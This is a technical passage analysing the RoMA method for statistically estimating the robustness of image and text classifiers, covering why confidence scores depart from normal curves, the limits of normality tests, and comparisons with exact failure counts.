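The main advantage of a normal fit is that it needs few samples. Levy and Katz mention a few hundred, and even the 1,000 in their experiments are very few for estimating probabilities far below one in a thousand. They contrast this with importance sampling, where a few samples with large weights can distort the whole estimate. No single score has that much influence on a normal fit, because each is between 0 and 1 and contributes equally to the mean. This makes the fit stable but also insensitive to a small group of unusually high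 scores, which may be the best evidence about failures.

Levy and Katz also stress that RoMA doesn't assume Lipschitz continuity, a limit on how fast the network's output can change as its input changes. They say that importance-sampling methods typically need this assumption, and Levy and colleagues add that modern networks frequently violate it. RoMA instead makes an assumption about the distribution of the network's scores. The tester can check that assumption against the sample, but only over the range the sampled scores cover. Levy and Perl call the dependence on normality the most critical threat to the internal validity of their certification scheme.

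Finally, RoMA returns a failure notice instead of a robustness score when a statistical test finds that the confidence scores don't fit a normal curve. Without this check, it would return a number however badly the curve fitted. In the experiment comparing categories of images, RoMA returned a robustness score for about 90% of the images and a failure notice for the rest. Levy and Katz argue that the check makes the returned scores sound. That claim is too strong, because the test can miss a departure from normality, but rejecting the clearest misfits is still better than ignoring them.

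A failure notice is useful only if the tester accepts it. Levy and Katz suggest that a larger sample or a different input can sometimes get around one. A larger sample makes the test better at detecting real departures from normality, so it should help only when the rejection happened by chance. Drawing new samples until one passes defeats the purpose of the test, and a score for a different input doesn't measure the robustness of the one that failed.

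Levy and Perl propose two other responses. The first is to list every perturbation and count the failures exactly, which is feasible for single-letter typing errors in a sentence but not for noise in an image. The second is to change the set of perturbations until the scores become normal, for example by replacing whole words instead of letters, and to state which perturbations the certificate doesn't cover. This can give a valid estimate for the new perturbations, but the failure probability under the original ones remains unknown.

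## Why confidence scores depart from a normal curve

Levy and Katz found normally distributed runner-up scores for only 1,282 of 10,000 test images. When the noise is small enough, a normal distribution approximates the logits well, because the effects of small random changes to thousands of pixels add up. The approximation becomes less reliable after the softmax function turns the logits into scores and the tester picks the highest wrong one.

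### Why a normal curve is plausible

Over a short enough distance, a smooth function is almost a straight line. If a logit is nearly linear around the original image, its value on a perturbed copy is its original value plus a weighted sum of the pixel changes:

logit of the copy ≈ original logit + w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w_d e_d,

where eᵢ is the change to the i-th pixel value and wᵢ is the slope of the logit in that direction. As with a linear classifier, normal noise on the pixels therefore gives a normal logit. The difference between two logits is then normal too.

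RoMA's experiments use uniform noise, for which the central limit theorem gives nearly the same result. The theorem applies to the sum over pixel values within one copy, and a CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 of them. If the slopes are all of similar size, the sum's tail probability at four standard deviations is only about 0.4% below that of a normal distribution.

The normal approximation fails when the logit depends mostly on a few pixels. If only ten pixel values affect the logit, all equally strongly, it can never move more than 5.5 standard deviations from its mean, because at that point all ten changes have reached the limit ε. A normal curve would still put about 2 in 100 million copies beyond that point.

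The Berry–Esseen theorem bounds the error of the normal approximation. For a sum of independent terms with mean zero, the true probability of falling below any given value differs from the normal one by at most 0.56R, where R is the sum of the terms' average cubed absolute values divided by the cube of the sum's standard deviation. For uniform noise and 3,072 equal slopes, this bound is 0.013.

This limit applies to the absolute error, so it is of little use for small probabilities. An error of up to 0.013 is tolerable in an estimate of 0.30, but it is more than 400 times as large as an estimate of 0.00003. An image would need more than five billion pixel values to bring the limit down to 0.00001. Other versions of the theorem give tighter limits far from the mean, but those limits shrink much more slowly than the normal tail does.

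The logit also has to stay nearly linear over the whole perturbation, which can be large even when each pixel value changes only a little. At a radius of 0.04 per pixel value, a typical uniform perturbation of a CIFAR-10 photograph has a Euclidean length of 1.28, slightly more than the certified radius of 1.1 in the earlier smoothing example.

### Calculating robustness from slopes

If the logits are linear, a tester who knows their slopes can calculate the failure probability without counting failures. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, turned this idea into estimators for classifiers with any number of labels. For two labels and normal noise of standard deviation σ, the probability that the network keeps its answer is

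Φ(g/(σ‖∇g‖)),

where g is the lead of the original label's logit over the other one and ‖∇g‖ is the steepest slope of that lead. A lead of 4, a slope of 8 and a σ of 0.125 give a z-score of 4 and a failure probability of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵.

With more labels, one perturbation can put several wrong labels ahead of the original one, so adding up their separate probabilities would count some perturbed copies more than once. Han and colleagues avoid this with a multivariate normal distribution, which describes all the leads together, including the correlations between them, which were strong in the networks they tested.

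The simplest estimator takes the leads and slopes from the original image. A second averages them over a few noisy copies to get a straight line that fits better across the whole range of the noise. This averaged estimator needed about five to ten copies to give a stable result, compared with about 10,000 for direct counting. For 50 CIFAR-10 photographs on a graphics processor, with the copies processed in batches, direct counting took 35 seconds, the averaged estimator 2 seconds and the simplest one less than a second.

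The results agreed with the linear argument. Both estimators matched direct counting closely at low noise and less closely at high noise, and the averaged one was more accurate. Both stayed accurate up to higher noise levels when networks were trained to have gentle slopes, though the strongest version of that training lowered accuracy on clean images from 94% to 85%. The network's confidence in the unperturbed image was a poor substitute for the estimators because it reflects the lead but not the slope, which determines how quickly noise reduces the lead.

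This is good evidence that the linear argument works for ordinary failure rates, but it doesn't show whether the argument works for tiny ones. The reference values came from 10,000 copies per image, too few to measure a failure probability of one in a million. Han and colleagues wanted to find vulnerable images and compare categories, and neither task requires such precision. Their estimators also need the network's slopes, which a tester who sees only confidence scores doesn't have.

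For two labels, their theoretical error bound grows with the noise and with the ratio of curvature to slope, as expected. For more labels, the printed bound multiplies together one such ratio for each wrong label. This can't be right, because a single wrong label with a perfectly linear lead would make the whole bound zero, however curved the other leads were.

### Softmax skews the scores

Even if the logits are exactly normal, the confidence scores are not. With two labels, the wrong label's score s depends only on the logit difference D, the wrong label's logit minus the right one's:

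s = 1/(1 + e^(−D)).

This function maps the whole number line unevenly into the range from 0 to 1. At D = −4 the score is 0.018. Raising D by 1 adds 0.029 to the score, but lowering it by 1 subtracts only 0.011. A symmetric distribution of logit differences centered there therefore becomes a distribution of scores with a long upper tail. Near a score of 1, the long tail is on the lower side. Near a score of 0.5, the function is almost straight, so a narrow normal distribution of logit differences produces nearly normal scores.

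The two worked examples in the original RoMA paper fit this pattern. The first set of scores, which passed the normality test, had a mean of 0.499, where softmax causes almost no skew. The second set, which failed, had a typical score of 0.36.

The second example can be checked further using the log-odds of a score s, ln(s/(1 − s)), which equal the logit difference when there are two labels. If the log-odds are normally distributed with a small spread, the Box–Cox power λ that best removes the skew from the scores is approximately m/(1 − m), where m is the typical score. For m = 0.36 this gives λ = 0.56, and SciPy's fit to the data gave 0.534. Two images are weak evidence, and the network had ten labels, but softmax alone can account for the departure from normality in this example.

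### Taking the highest wrong score adds more skew

The runner-up score is the maximum over all wrong labels. When the top few of these scores are close, noise raises the maximum if it raises any one of them, but lowers it only if it lowers all of them. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) proves that this asymmetry biases max pooling upward, where max pooling is a network operation that keeps only the highest of a group of values. The paper also covers the case where one value leads by so much that noise never changes which is highest. The maximum then behaves like a single noisy value, so taking it adds no skew.

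The effect on a failure estimate can be large. For example, suppose a ten-label classifier has nine wrong labels whose logit differences are independent and normal, each with mean −4 and standard deviation 1. The probability that at least one difference exceeds zero and changes the answer is 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. The highest of the nine differences has a mean of −2.51 and a standard deviation of 0.60, so a normal fit to it gives a z-score of 4.2 and a failure probability of 1.3 × 10⁻⁵. This estimate is 22 times too low, even though each difference is exactly normal and the calculation doesn't involve softmax.

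Nine equal and independent rivals are an extreme case. Real logit differences are correlated, partly because they all include the right label's logit, and correlation makes the maximum behave more like a single value. The skewness in this example is about 0.4, which a sample of 1,000 would usually reveal. (Skewness is a standard measure of asymmetry, and a normal distribution has a skewness of zero.)

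### Kinks and curvature

Most image classifiers are built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. If a unit's input is normally distributed with a mean three standard deviations above zero, the unit replaces only 0.13% of inputs with zero. If the mean is half a standard deviation above zero, it replaces 31%, and the output is a truncated bell curve with a spike at zero. *May the Noise be with you* (2023) makes the general point that a ReLU unit's output is not normal, but approaches normality as the mean of its input moves away from zero.

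The kinks in these units divide a network's input space into regions, and within each region every logit is an exact linear function of the input. Chaudhari and Moura (2025) prove in *ReLU Networks as Random Functions* that when the input noise is normal, the network's output distribution is made of truncated normal curves, one for each region the noise reaches. The logits therefore look normal if nearly all perturbed copies stay in one region, but may not if the copies spread over many regions with different slopes.

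The mixture matters most when the kink lies between the samples and the failure threshold. Suppose the logit difference has a mean of −4 and a standard deviation of 1, but its slope changes three standard deviations above the mean. Only one or two of 1,000 copies will land beyond that point, so the sample looks the same whatever the new slope is.

| Slope beyond the kink | True failure probability | Normal fit to the other copies |
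|---|---|---|
| Twice as steep | 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Unchanged | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Half as steep | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Flat | 0 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ |

Smooth curvature has a similar effect. Suppose the logit difference is −4 + z + 0.02(z² − 1), where z is a standard normal variable. Its skewness is only 0.12, but the failure probability is 9.2 × 10⁻⁵, almost three times what a normal fit gives. If the sign of the curved term is reversed, the normal fit gives about five times the true failure probability.

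Curvature concentrated in a few directions, especially the one in which the logit is steepest, changes the shape of the logit's distribution. Han and colleagues point out that in an image with very many pixels, the total squared noise is nearly the same in every noisy copy. Curvature spread evenly over all directions therefore shifts the logit's mean without changing the distribution's shape.

Someone with access to the weights can calculate the output distribution instead of assuming one. Chaudhari and Moura tested their formulas on a small network with three hidden layers of four units each. Their results agreed closely with a million random samples, and the cumulative distribution of the output had jumps. A jump means that one exact value occurs with positive probability, which happens when all the units in a layer output zero and the network returns a constant. Chaudhari and Moura instead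 attribute the jumps to truncation over separate intervals, but a gap between intervals would make the cumulative curve flat.

*Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks* (Kofnov, Kapla and colleagues, 2025) computes guaranteed limits on the whole distribution of a network's outputs for noise of bounded size. The method also handles softmax and smooth activation functions by enclosing them between two piecewise linear ones. In places, even large random samples gave estimates outside the guaranteed limits. The main obstacle is the amount of computation, since the number of linear regions can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Kofnov and colleagues worked with small tables of data, such as measurements of iris flowers, and one of their examples used just two inputs, while a photograph has thousands.

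### Swapped words and letters

The linear argument depends on many small, independent changes to the input, but replacing words in a text makes a few large ones. In the word-replacement tests of Levy and colleagues, a language model labels sentences as positive or negative. Replacing "the" may barely affect the score, while replacing "great" can change the label. The scores then cluster according to which words were replaced.

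Suppose that 90% of the variants leave the decisive word unchanged and have log-odds with mean −6 and standard deviation 0.5, while the other 10% change it and have log-odds with mean −1 and standard deviation 1. A variant fails if its log-odds exceed zero, which happens 1.6% of the time. A normal curve fitted to all the variants gives a failure rate of 0.03%, about 50 times too low. A tester would notice the error, because 1,000 variants would contain about 16 failures. If only one variant in 10,000 changed the decisive word, a sample of 1,000 would contain no such variants nine times out of ten.

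Spelling errors can also make a very small estimate of the failure probability meaningless. A sentence of 60 letters has 1,500 variants with one letter replaced by another. If all are equally likely, the failure probability is either zero or at least one in 1,500, so a normal fit that gives one in a million must be wrong, however well the curve matches the scores.

### Very small and very large radii

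Levy and Katz noticed that the Box–Cox transformation failed more often at small and large values of ε than in between. Over the range of radii in one experiment, RoMA returned a score for 82% of its queries, compared with 90% at ε = 0.04 alone. Levy and Katz speculate that with a tiny radius, all copies receive similar scores, so the distribution is nearly uniform, while with a huge radius, the copies cover so much of the input space that all labels, and therefore all scores, become about equally common. Box–Cox would then fail in both cases because no power transformation can make a flat distribution normal.

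The explanation for small radii conflicts with the linear argument. Scores that lie close together have a small standard deviation, but their distribution isn't necessarily flat. The result of the Anderson–Darling test doesn't depend on scale. A smaller radius should also make the logits more linear and the softmax function straighter over the range they cover. Under uniform noise, the distribution would become flat only if one or two pixels dominated the change in the score. Rounding is another possible cause, since a very small perturbation may change the scores so little that the computer can store only a few distinct values. Levy and Katz don't report an experiment that would distinguish between these explanations.

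The explanation for large radii is more plausible, because large perturbations move copies of the image across many kinks and into regions where the network assigns other labels. The scores then follow a mixture distribution, which is not necessarily flat. If most of the heavily perturbed images received the same wrong label, the scores would cluster near 1.

### How the choice of scale changes the estimate

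A two-label classifier can be used to isolate the effect of softmax. In this example, the wrong label's logit minus the correct label's is exactly normal across perturbed copies of an input, with mean −4 and standard deviation 1. A copy fails when the wrong label's score exceeds 0.5, which happens when this difference exceeds zero. The true failure probability is the area beyond a z-score of 4, or 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. The table shows the estimates from normal fits on four scales, assuming a sample large enough to make random error negligible.

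| Scale | Mean | Standard deviation | Failure threshold | z-score | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | 0.028 | 0.032 | 0.5 | 14.8 | about 10⁻⁴⁹ |
| Logarithm of the score | −4.03 | 0.97 | −0.69 | 3.43 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Box–Cox, λ = 0.028 | −3.80 | 0.87 | −0.69 | 3.58 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Logit difference | −4 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ |

A normal curve fitted to the raw scores underestimates the probability of exceeding the 0.5 threshold by a factor of more than 10⁴⁴. Most scores lie below 0.05, so their standard deviation is small and the threshold is many standard deviations above the mean. The fitted curve also lacks the long upper tail that softmax creates. This mistake is easy to catch because the scores have a skewness of 3.6, and any normality test would reject normality with a sample of 1,000.

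The fit to the logarithms instead gives an estimate about nine times too high. For small scores, the logarithm is almost equal to the logit difference, so most of the distribution looks right. Nearer the threshold, the logarithm levels off. A copy with a logit difference of 0 has a score whose logarithm is −0.69, so the threshold is 0.69 closer to the mean, while the standard deviation is only 0.03 smaller.

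This mistake is hard to catch. The logarithms have a skewness of −0.08, and the random error of the skewness in a sample of 1,000 normal values is also about 0.08. A test of skewness at the 5% level would detect the difference in only about one sample in six.

RoMA would reject the raw scores and apply a Box–Cox transformation. With unlimited data, the best λ is 0.028, which removes nearly all of the skew, but the estimate is still five times too high. With 1,000 copies, λ would typically fall between about −0.02 and 0.08, and that variation alone moves the estimate between roughly 5 × 10⁻⁴ and 5 × 10⁻⁵. All of these estimates are above the true probability, so RoMA would err on the safe side here. A tester can't rely on this, because wrong labels with nearly equal scores or a steeper slope beyond a kink push the error in the other direction.

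The fit to the logit difference is exact only because the example assumes that the difference is normal. In real networks, using logits instead of scores removes the distortion due to softmax, but the maximum over wrong labels, the kinks and the clumps still affect the logits.

The same choice affects Levy and Katz's second worked example. Their Box–Cox fit gave a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, but if the log-odds of the scores are normal instead, their printed figures give about 1 in 29,000. The estimates differ by a factor of about three, even though the two scales are so similar in shape at a typical score of 0.36 that it would be hard to tell from 10,000 copies on which scale the scores are closer to normal.

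## Checking whether scores are normal, and what a passed test shows

Only Levy, Katz and their co-authors appear to have measured how often runner-up scores pass a normality test. On images, the raw scores usually failed, but a Box–Cox transformation made most of the failing ones pass. On sentences with typing errors, the scores failed even after the transformation.

### How often scores passed

Levy and Katz tested VGG16, an image classifier trained for 200 passes through the CIFAR-10 training photographs. The raw scores of 1,282 of the 10,000 test images passed the normality test. When raw scores failed, the algorithm applied a Box–Cox transformation and tested them again. With this second test, it returned a robustness score for 90.48% of images at a radius of 0.04, and for 82% of queries over a range of radii.

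Both runs with Box–Cox used 1,000 copies per image. Levy and Katz don't give the radius or the number of copies behind the figure of 1,282. If the settings were the same as in the run at 0.04, 7,766 of the 8,718 images that had failed, or 89%, passed after the transformation.

For text, Levy and colleagues used two versions of BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, trained to label film-review sentences as positive or negative. Under word replacement, the scores were normal for 81.60% of 1,821 sentences with the best version saved during training and 75.07% with the last version.

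| Network | Perturbation | Inputs | Copies per input | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Uniform noise | 10,000 images | Not stated | 12.8% normal before Box–Cox |
| VGG16 | Uniform noise, radius 0.04 | 10,000 images | 1,000 | 90.5% passed, with or without Box–Cox |
| VGG16 | Uniform noise, several radii | 10,000 images per radius | 1,000 | 82% passed, with or without Box–Cox |
| BERT, best version | Word replacement | 1,821 sentences | Up to 1,000 | 81.6% normal, stage not stated |
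| BERT, last version | Word replacement | 1,821 sentences | Up to 1,000 | 75.1% normal, stage not stated |
| BERT | Single-letter typing errors | 500 sentences | 500 | Not normal, even after Box–Cox |

The 2025 paper doesn't state whether the BERT percentages are from before or after the transformation. The abstract of the revised version, *Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2026), doesn't settle the question either.

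The percentages make more sense if they were measured after the transformation. Exactly normal data pass RoMA's cut-off of 0.15 only 85% of the time. If Levy and colleagues kept that cut-off, a raw pass rate of 81.6% would mean that nearly all the sentences had normal scores or that many samples were too small to reveal a departure from normality. Normal raw scores would be surprising, because replacing a decisive word makes the score jump. A confident classifier with two labels also gives runner-up scores near zero, where softmax skews them strongly. Small samples are possible, though, since a short sentence may have far fewer than 1,000 acceptable variants.

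The result for typing errors is also hard to interpret. Levy and colleagues write that "the output" was not normally distributed according to the test, but they don't say what share of sentences failed. They may have tested each sentence separately or pooled all 250,000 scores. Pooling would mix sentences with different average scores, so the pooled scores could fail the test even if each sentence's own scores were normal. The robustness estimates for these sentences were still close to the exact values.

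Later work on RoMA adds no new pass rates. For gRoMA, Levy and colleagues used a different image classifier, DenseNet, but they cite the original RoMA paper to justify the normality assumption. Levy and Perl describe how a developer would test the scores of a braking camera, but they report no measured scores. Their claim that the assumption "holds reliably for image classifiers" is not true of raw scores, fewer than 13% of which passed. It is more defensible for transformed scores, although about one image in ten still failed.

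### Evidence from other researchers

No independent group appears to have repeated these measurements. The closest evidence comes from *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (2025), which tested the logits of a Bayesian neural network that classifies handwritten digits. Such a network draws new weights for each run, so its logits vary even when the image stays the same. Across 500 runs on each of 1,000 images, the correct label's logit was normally distributed for only two of them.

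The randomness here came from the weights instead of the input, so this is not a replication. The linear argument for normal logits concerns small changes to many pixels, and it doesn't carry over directly to changes in weights. But the result shows that using logits instead of confidence scores doesn't guarantee normality.

In the same experiment, every logit passed a test for having a single peak, although almost none was normal. A single smooth hump in a histogram is therefore weak evidence of normality, although people commonly rely on it. The histogram is even less informative about the tail, where the bars are too short to see.

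### What the cut-off of 0.15 does

A p-value above 0.15 doesn't give the probability that the scores are normal. Levy and Katz describe their cut-off as "guaranteeing that no major deviation from normality was found". This is correct in that the test found no major deviation, but one may still exist, and the failure probability depends on whether it does.

The cut-off rejects 15% of normal samples, but RoMA applies Box–Cox to rejected samples and tests them again. The second test is easier to pass because SciPy chose λ using the same scores. Choosing λ this way lowers A², just as fitting the mean and standard deviation does, but the usual critical value accounts only for fitting the mean and standard deviation.

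Choosing λ mainly removes skewness, which accounts for about a sixth of the average A² of normal data. In large samples, this should lower the average from 0.38 to 0.32 and the share of good fits that exceed the critical value of 0.56 from 15% to roughly 5%.

The published pass rates are consistent with this. If the 89% rescue rate is right, it exceeds the 85% that a correctly calibrated test would pass even if every transformed sample were exactly normal. The estimate also changes how to interpret the failure notices. Levy and Katz's algorithm rejected 952 images at a radius of 0.04, but about 500 would have failed by chance even if the transformation had worked perfectly on every image.

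A tester can find the right critical value by simulation:

1. Choose λ for the real scores and fit a normal curve to the transformed scores.
2. Draw an artificial sample of the same size from that curve and reverse the transformation.
3. Choose a new λ for the artificial sample, fit a new curve and calculate A².
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few thousand times and use the value that 15% of the results exceed.

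This restores the intended strictness and requires no further runs of the network.

CLEVER, a robustness score introduced in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018), has a similar problem. It is based on how steeply a network's output changes around an input. CLEVER fits a reverse Weibull distribution, a curve with a fixed upper limit, to the largest slopes found in batches of samples. The paper reports that a test at the 5% level did not reject this curve in 93% to 100% of cases, and concludes that the curve fits well.

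In about half of the settings, the test rejected nothing. Even a perfect curve should fail a 5% test about one time in twenty, so the absence of failures suggests that the test was too lenient, probably because the curve was fitted to the same slopes used to test it.

### Larger samples find smaller departures

The Anderson–Darling statistic measures the strength of the evidence against normality, which depends on the sample size as well as on the shape of the distribution. For slightly skewed data, the average value is approximately

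A² ≈ 0.38 + 0.011ng²,

where n is the number of copies and g is the skewness. The 0.38 is the average for normal data, and the other term grows in proportion to n.

The normal fit to the slightly curved logit difference discussed earlier, whose skewness was 0.12, gave a failure probability just over a third of the true value. The table shows how the test performs on this distribution as the sample grows.

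| Copies | Average A² | Usual result at a critical value of 0.56 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.40 | Pass |
| 1,000 | 0.54 | Pass somewhat more often than fail |
| 10,000 | 1.9 | Fail |
| 100,000 | 16 | Fail |

The error in the estimated failure probability is the same in every row, but the tester would usually accept the fit with 100 copies and almost never accept it with 10,000.

This is why drawing larger samples, as Levy and Katz suggest, should not help scores pass the test if they really depart from normality. Drawing fewer copies makes a pass more likely, so a rule for issuing certificates has to fix the number in advance.

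Pass rates from different studies are also hard to compare, because a sentence with 50 variants passes more easily than one with 1,000, even if both distributions have the same shape. If Levy and Katz had tested 10,000 copies of each image, fewer than 1,282 images would probably have passed.

Very large samples have the opposite problem and can fail a normality test because of departures from normality too small to matter. *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks* (2023) describes this problem for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The paper proposes checking whether the test would accept the distribution if a small fraction of the samples were removed.

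Trimming makes sense in that paper, which compares the typical behaviour of networks from different training runs. It is dangerous when estimating rare failures, because the few scores that don't fit a normal distribution may be the failures. The tester needs to know how much a departure from normality changes the estimate, which a p-value doesn't measure.

### A failure region that the sample misses

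The test examines only the scores in the sample. Suppose 9,999 out of 10,000 perturbations of an image give normally distributed runner-up scores with a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The remaining one lands in a small region where the network gives a wrong label a score of 0.90. With a failure threshold of 0.60, the true failure probability is 10⁻⁴.

A sample of 1,000 copies misses the region with probability 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. The sampled scores are then exactly normal, and 85% of such samples pass the first test. The z-score is (0.60 − 0.30)/0.05 = 6, so RoMA estimates a failure probability of about 10⁻⁹, which is 100,000 times too low. This happens in about three samples out of four.

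The test worked correctly in these cases, since the scores it was applied to were normal. A stricter cut-off would reject more samples at random, but it would not pick out the ones that missed the region.

If one of the 1,000 copies does land in the region, the mean barely changes and the standard deviation rises to 0.053. The z-score falls to 5.6 and the fitted failure probability rises only to about 10⁻⁸, although counting the one failure directly would give 10⁻³. The test is useful here because the widened curve no longer matches the other 999 scores, and A² rises to roughly 1.6. Box–Cox can't pull in the one high score without skewing the rest, so RoMA will usually return a failure notice.

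The danger is that the tester may discard the sample as a fluke and draw another 1,000 copies, which would have a 90% chance of missing the region. The failed test was the only warning, and the single high score that caused it was more informative than the fitted curve.

Even a sample of 10,000 copies misses the region 37% of the time, and reducing that chance to 5% takes about 30,000. By the rule of three, 1,000 copies can exclude only regions more common than 0.3%. Any conclusions drawn from the normal fit beyond that limit assume that no rarer region exists, and the sample provides no evidence about this.

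In the example, the algorithm accepts a non-normal distribution and returns a wrong score. This contradicts Levy and Katz's claim that the Anderson–Darling test "guarantees the soundness" of the scores. The claim would be defensible if it were limited to distributions that keep the shape seen in the sample all the way past the threshold.

Levy and Perl acknowledge in their discussion of limitations that if random sampling misses a narrow but catastrophic region, the robustness score will be too high, "falsely certifying an unsafe system". They say such regions are common in highly non-linear networks with very many parameters. These statements are hard to reconcile with their description of the certificate as a definitive upper bound on the true failure rate.

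Failing regions probably exist near most ordinary images, since Zhang and colleagues' attacks found a wrong answer near virtually every image they tested. The size of these regions is unknown. Many may be so small that random noise would practically never reach them, so an estimate of 10⁻⁹ could be right. But a passed normality test can't distinguish a region that noise hits once in 10,000 attempts from one it hits once in a trillion.

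### Checks that show more than a p-value

A quantile plot shows where the scores depart from the normal curve and by how much. It plots the i-th lowest of n scores against the z-score that has a fraction (i − 0.5)/n of the normal distribution below it. Normal scores lie close to a straight line whose slope is the standard deviation. If the points at the upper end bend above the line, high scores are more common than the curve predicts, and the fit will probably underestimate the failure probability. If they bend below it, the fit will probably give an overestimate.

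In the earlier example with nine equally strong wrong labels, the normal fit gave a failure probability 22 times too low. Under the fitted curve, the highest of the nine logit differences should exceed −0.66 in one copy in 1,000. It actually exceeds −0.31 that often, a level more than half a standard deviation higher. This gap would be visible at the upper end of a plot of several thousand copies.

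The highest few points scatter widely even when the scores are normal, so a single stray point is weak evidence of a bend. Plotting about twenty artificial normal samples of the same size on the same axes shows how much scatter to expect. The plot also shows how far the fit must be extrapolated. The last point is at a z-score of 3.3 with 1,000 copies and 4.9 with a million, so a threshold at 6 is beyond the end of the plot in both cases.

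Fresh copies provide a stronger check, because the curve has not been adjusted to them. Take the fit with a mean of 0.30, a standard deviation of 0.06 and a threshold of 0.60, which gave a failure probability of one in 3.5 million. The tester can draw 100,000 new copies and compare the number of scores above several lower levels with the prediction:

| Score level | z-score | Predicted number above it | Range allowing for error in the fit |
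|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 3 | 135 | 80 to 220 |
| 0.54 | 4 | 3 | 1 to 7 |
| 0.60 | 5 | 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.1 |

The ranges reflect the error in a curve fitted to 1,000 copies, and the new counts vary randomly as well. Twenty scores above 0.54, or a single score above 0.60, would still be clear evidence against the curve. At the speed Levy and Katz reported for their image classifier, 100,000 copies take about 22 seconds, so there is little reason to rely on 1,000 when the result for a single image matters.

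Fresh copies also help with the transformation. If the tester chooses λ using one set of scores and tests normality on another, the scores being tested can't pass just because λ was tailored to them. The first set should be much larger than the second. Otherwise, random error in λ will skew the second set, and the test will reject more than 15% of good fits.

Fitting the curve on several scales shows how much the estimated failure probability depends on the choice of scale, which the data may not determine. The tester can calculate the probability from the raw scores, the Box–Cox scores and the log-odds, and set aside any scale on which the quantile plot is clearly bent. If the remaining estimates range from one in 10,000 to one in 70,000, the range is a better summary than any one of them. If the required failure probability lies inside that range, the sample can't show whether the network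 meets the requirement.

Agreement between scales is weaker evidence than disagreement. In the example of the missed region, a fit to the log-odds gives about 10⁻⁷ instead of 10⁻⁹, but the true value is still 1,000 times higher. Every scale uses the same copies, so none can reveal a region those copies missed.

The CLEVER paper also proposes repeating the calculation with two and four times as many samples to see whether the score changes. If the estimate from a normal fit keeps rising as the sample grows, this suggests that the larger samples are reaching a heavier part of the tail. A stable estimate shows that random error is small, but not that the curve is right, because an estimate from the wrong curve also stabilizes with more samples.

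A tester can misuse these checks, like the normality test, by repeating them until one gives the desired answer. The tester should therefore choose the number of copies, the cut-off and the scales before looking at any scores, and keep every sample that led to a failure notice. The tester should also record how many inputs never received a score, since leaving them out can distort an average over many inputs.

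## Comparing fitted estimates with known answers

Comparing the estimated failure probability with the true one, where researchers have calculated or measured it, is a more direct check than a normality test. These comparisons cover probabilities from 95% down to one in a billion. RoMA's estimates were close to the true values when failures were common, but normal fits did little better than guessing in tests on rare events.

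### Exact answers for small networks

Levy and colleagues compared RoMA with Exact Count, an algorithm that Marzari and colleagues published in 2023. Exact Count calculates the share of a region of inputs on which a small network gives an unsafe answer. It does this by cutting the region into pieces:

1. Find out with a formal verification tool whether the network is safe on every input in the region. If so, count the whole region as safe.
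2. Otherwise, find out whether the network is unsafe on every input in the region. If so, count the whole region as unsafe.
3. If the region contains both kinds of input, cut it in two and repeat the procedure on each half.

The failure probability under uniform noise is the total volume of the unsafe pieces divided by the volume of the region. Suppose a network has one input between 0 and 1 and fails whenever the input exceeds 0.7. After cuts at 0.5, 0.75 and 0.625, everything below 0.625 is safe, everything above 0.75 is unsafe, and the piece in between is mixed. The failure probability must therefore be between 25% and 37.5%, and each further cut halves that range.

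The number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Halving the range of every input once gives 4 pieces for a network with two inputs and 1,024 for one with ten. For a CIFAR-10 photograph, which has 3,072 pixel values, the number of pieces has 925 digits.

Exact Count finished within 24 hours on six synthetic networks, which, judging by their names, had two or five inputs each. The table compares RoMA's errors on these networks with the standard error of direct counting, all in percentage points.

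| Inputs | True robustness score | RoMA's estimate | RoMA's error | Standard error of counting, 1,000 copies | Standard error of counting, 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79.12% | 79.24% | +0.12 | 1.29 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 44.56% | 45.56% | +1.00 | 1.57 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 31.80% | 32.06% | +0.26 | 1.47 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 89.40% | 90.36% | +0.96 | 0.97 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 49.67% | 49.52% | −0.15 | 1.58 | 0.50 |
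| 5 | 4.65% | 4.59% | −0.06 | 0.67 | 0.21 |

RoMA's typical error (the root mean square of the six) was 0.58 points. Direct counting would have needed about 5,000 copies per network to match that. Levy and colleagues don't state how many copies RoMA used, so we can't tell whether the normal fit helped. If RoMA used 1,000 copies, its error was less than half what counting would typically have given. If it used 10,000, counting would have been more accurate on average. With 10,000 copies, the errors of 1.00 and 0.96 would also be two and three times the standard error of counting, respectively, which would suggest that the normal curve fitted those networks poorly.

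Judging by its running times, RoMA may have used a large sample. It took about eight minutes per network, longer than Exact Count needed for two of the six. In the same time, the much larger image classifier that Levy and Katz tested could process about two million copies. With that many copies, random error would be only a few hundredths of a point, and nearly all of RoMA's error would come from the shape of the curve. But slow code could also explain the eight minutes.

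In either case, the comparison doesn't test extrapolation. The true failure probabilities ranged from 10.6% to 95.35%, so if the scores were normal, the failure threshold was always within about 1.7 standard deviations of the mean. A sample of 1,000 has plenty of scores on both sides of such a threshold, so a fitted curve can give nearly the right failure probability even if its tails are badly wrong.

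Exact Count ran out of time on six other networks, one synthetic and five from ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft on how to avoid collisions. RoMA estimated robustness scores between 97.21% and 99.18% for the ACAS Xu networks. Levy and colleagues describe these estimates as accurate, but they had no known answers to compare them with. They could have obtained nearly exact answers by testing random inputs and counting the results. If RoMA's estimates are about right, a million inputs per network would have given a standard error below 0.05 percentage points for all six.

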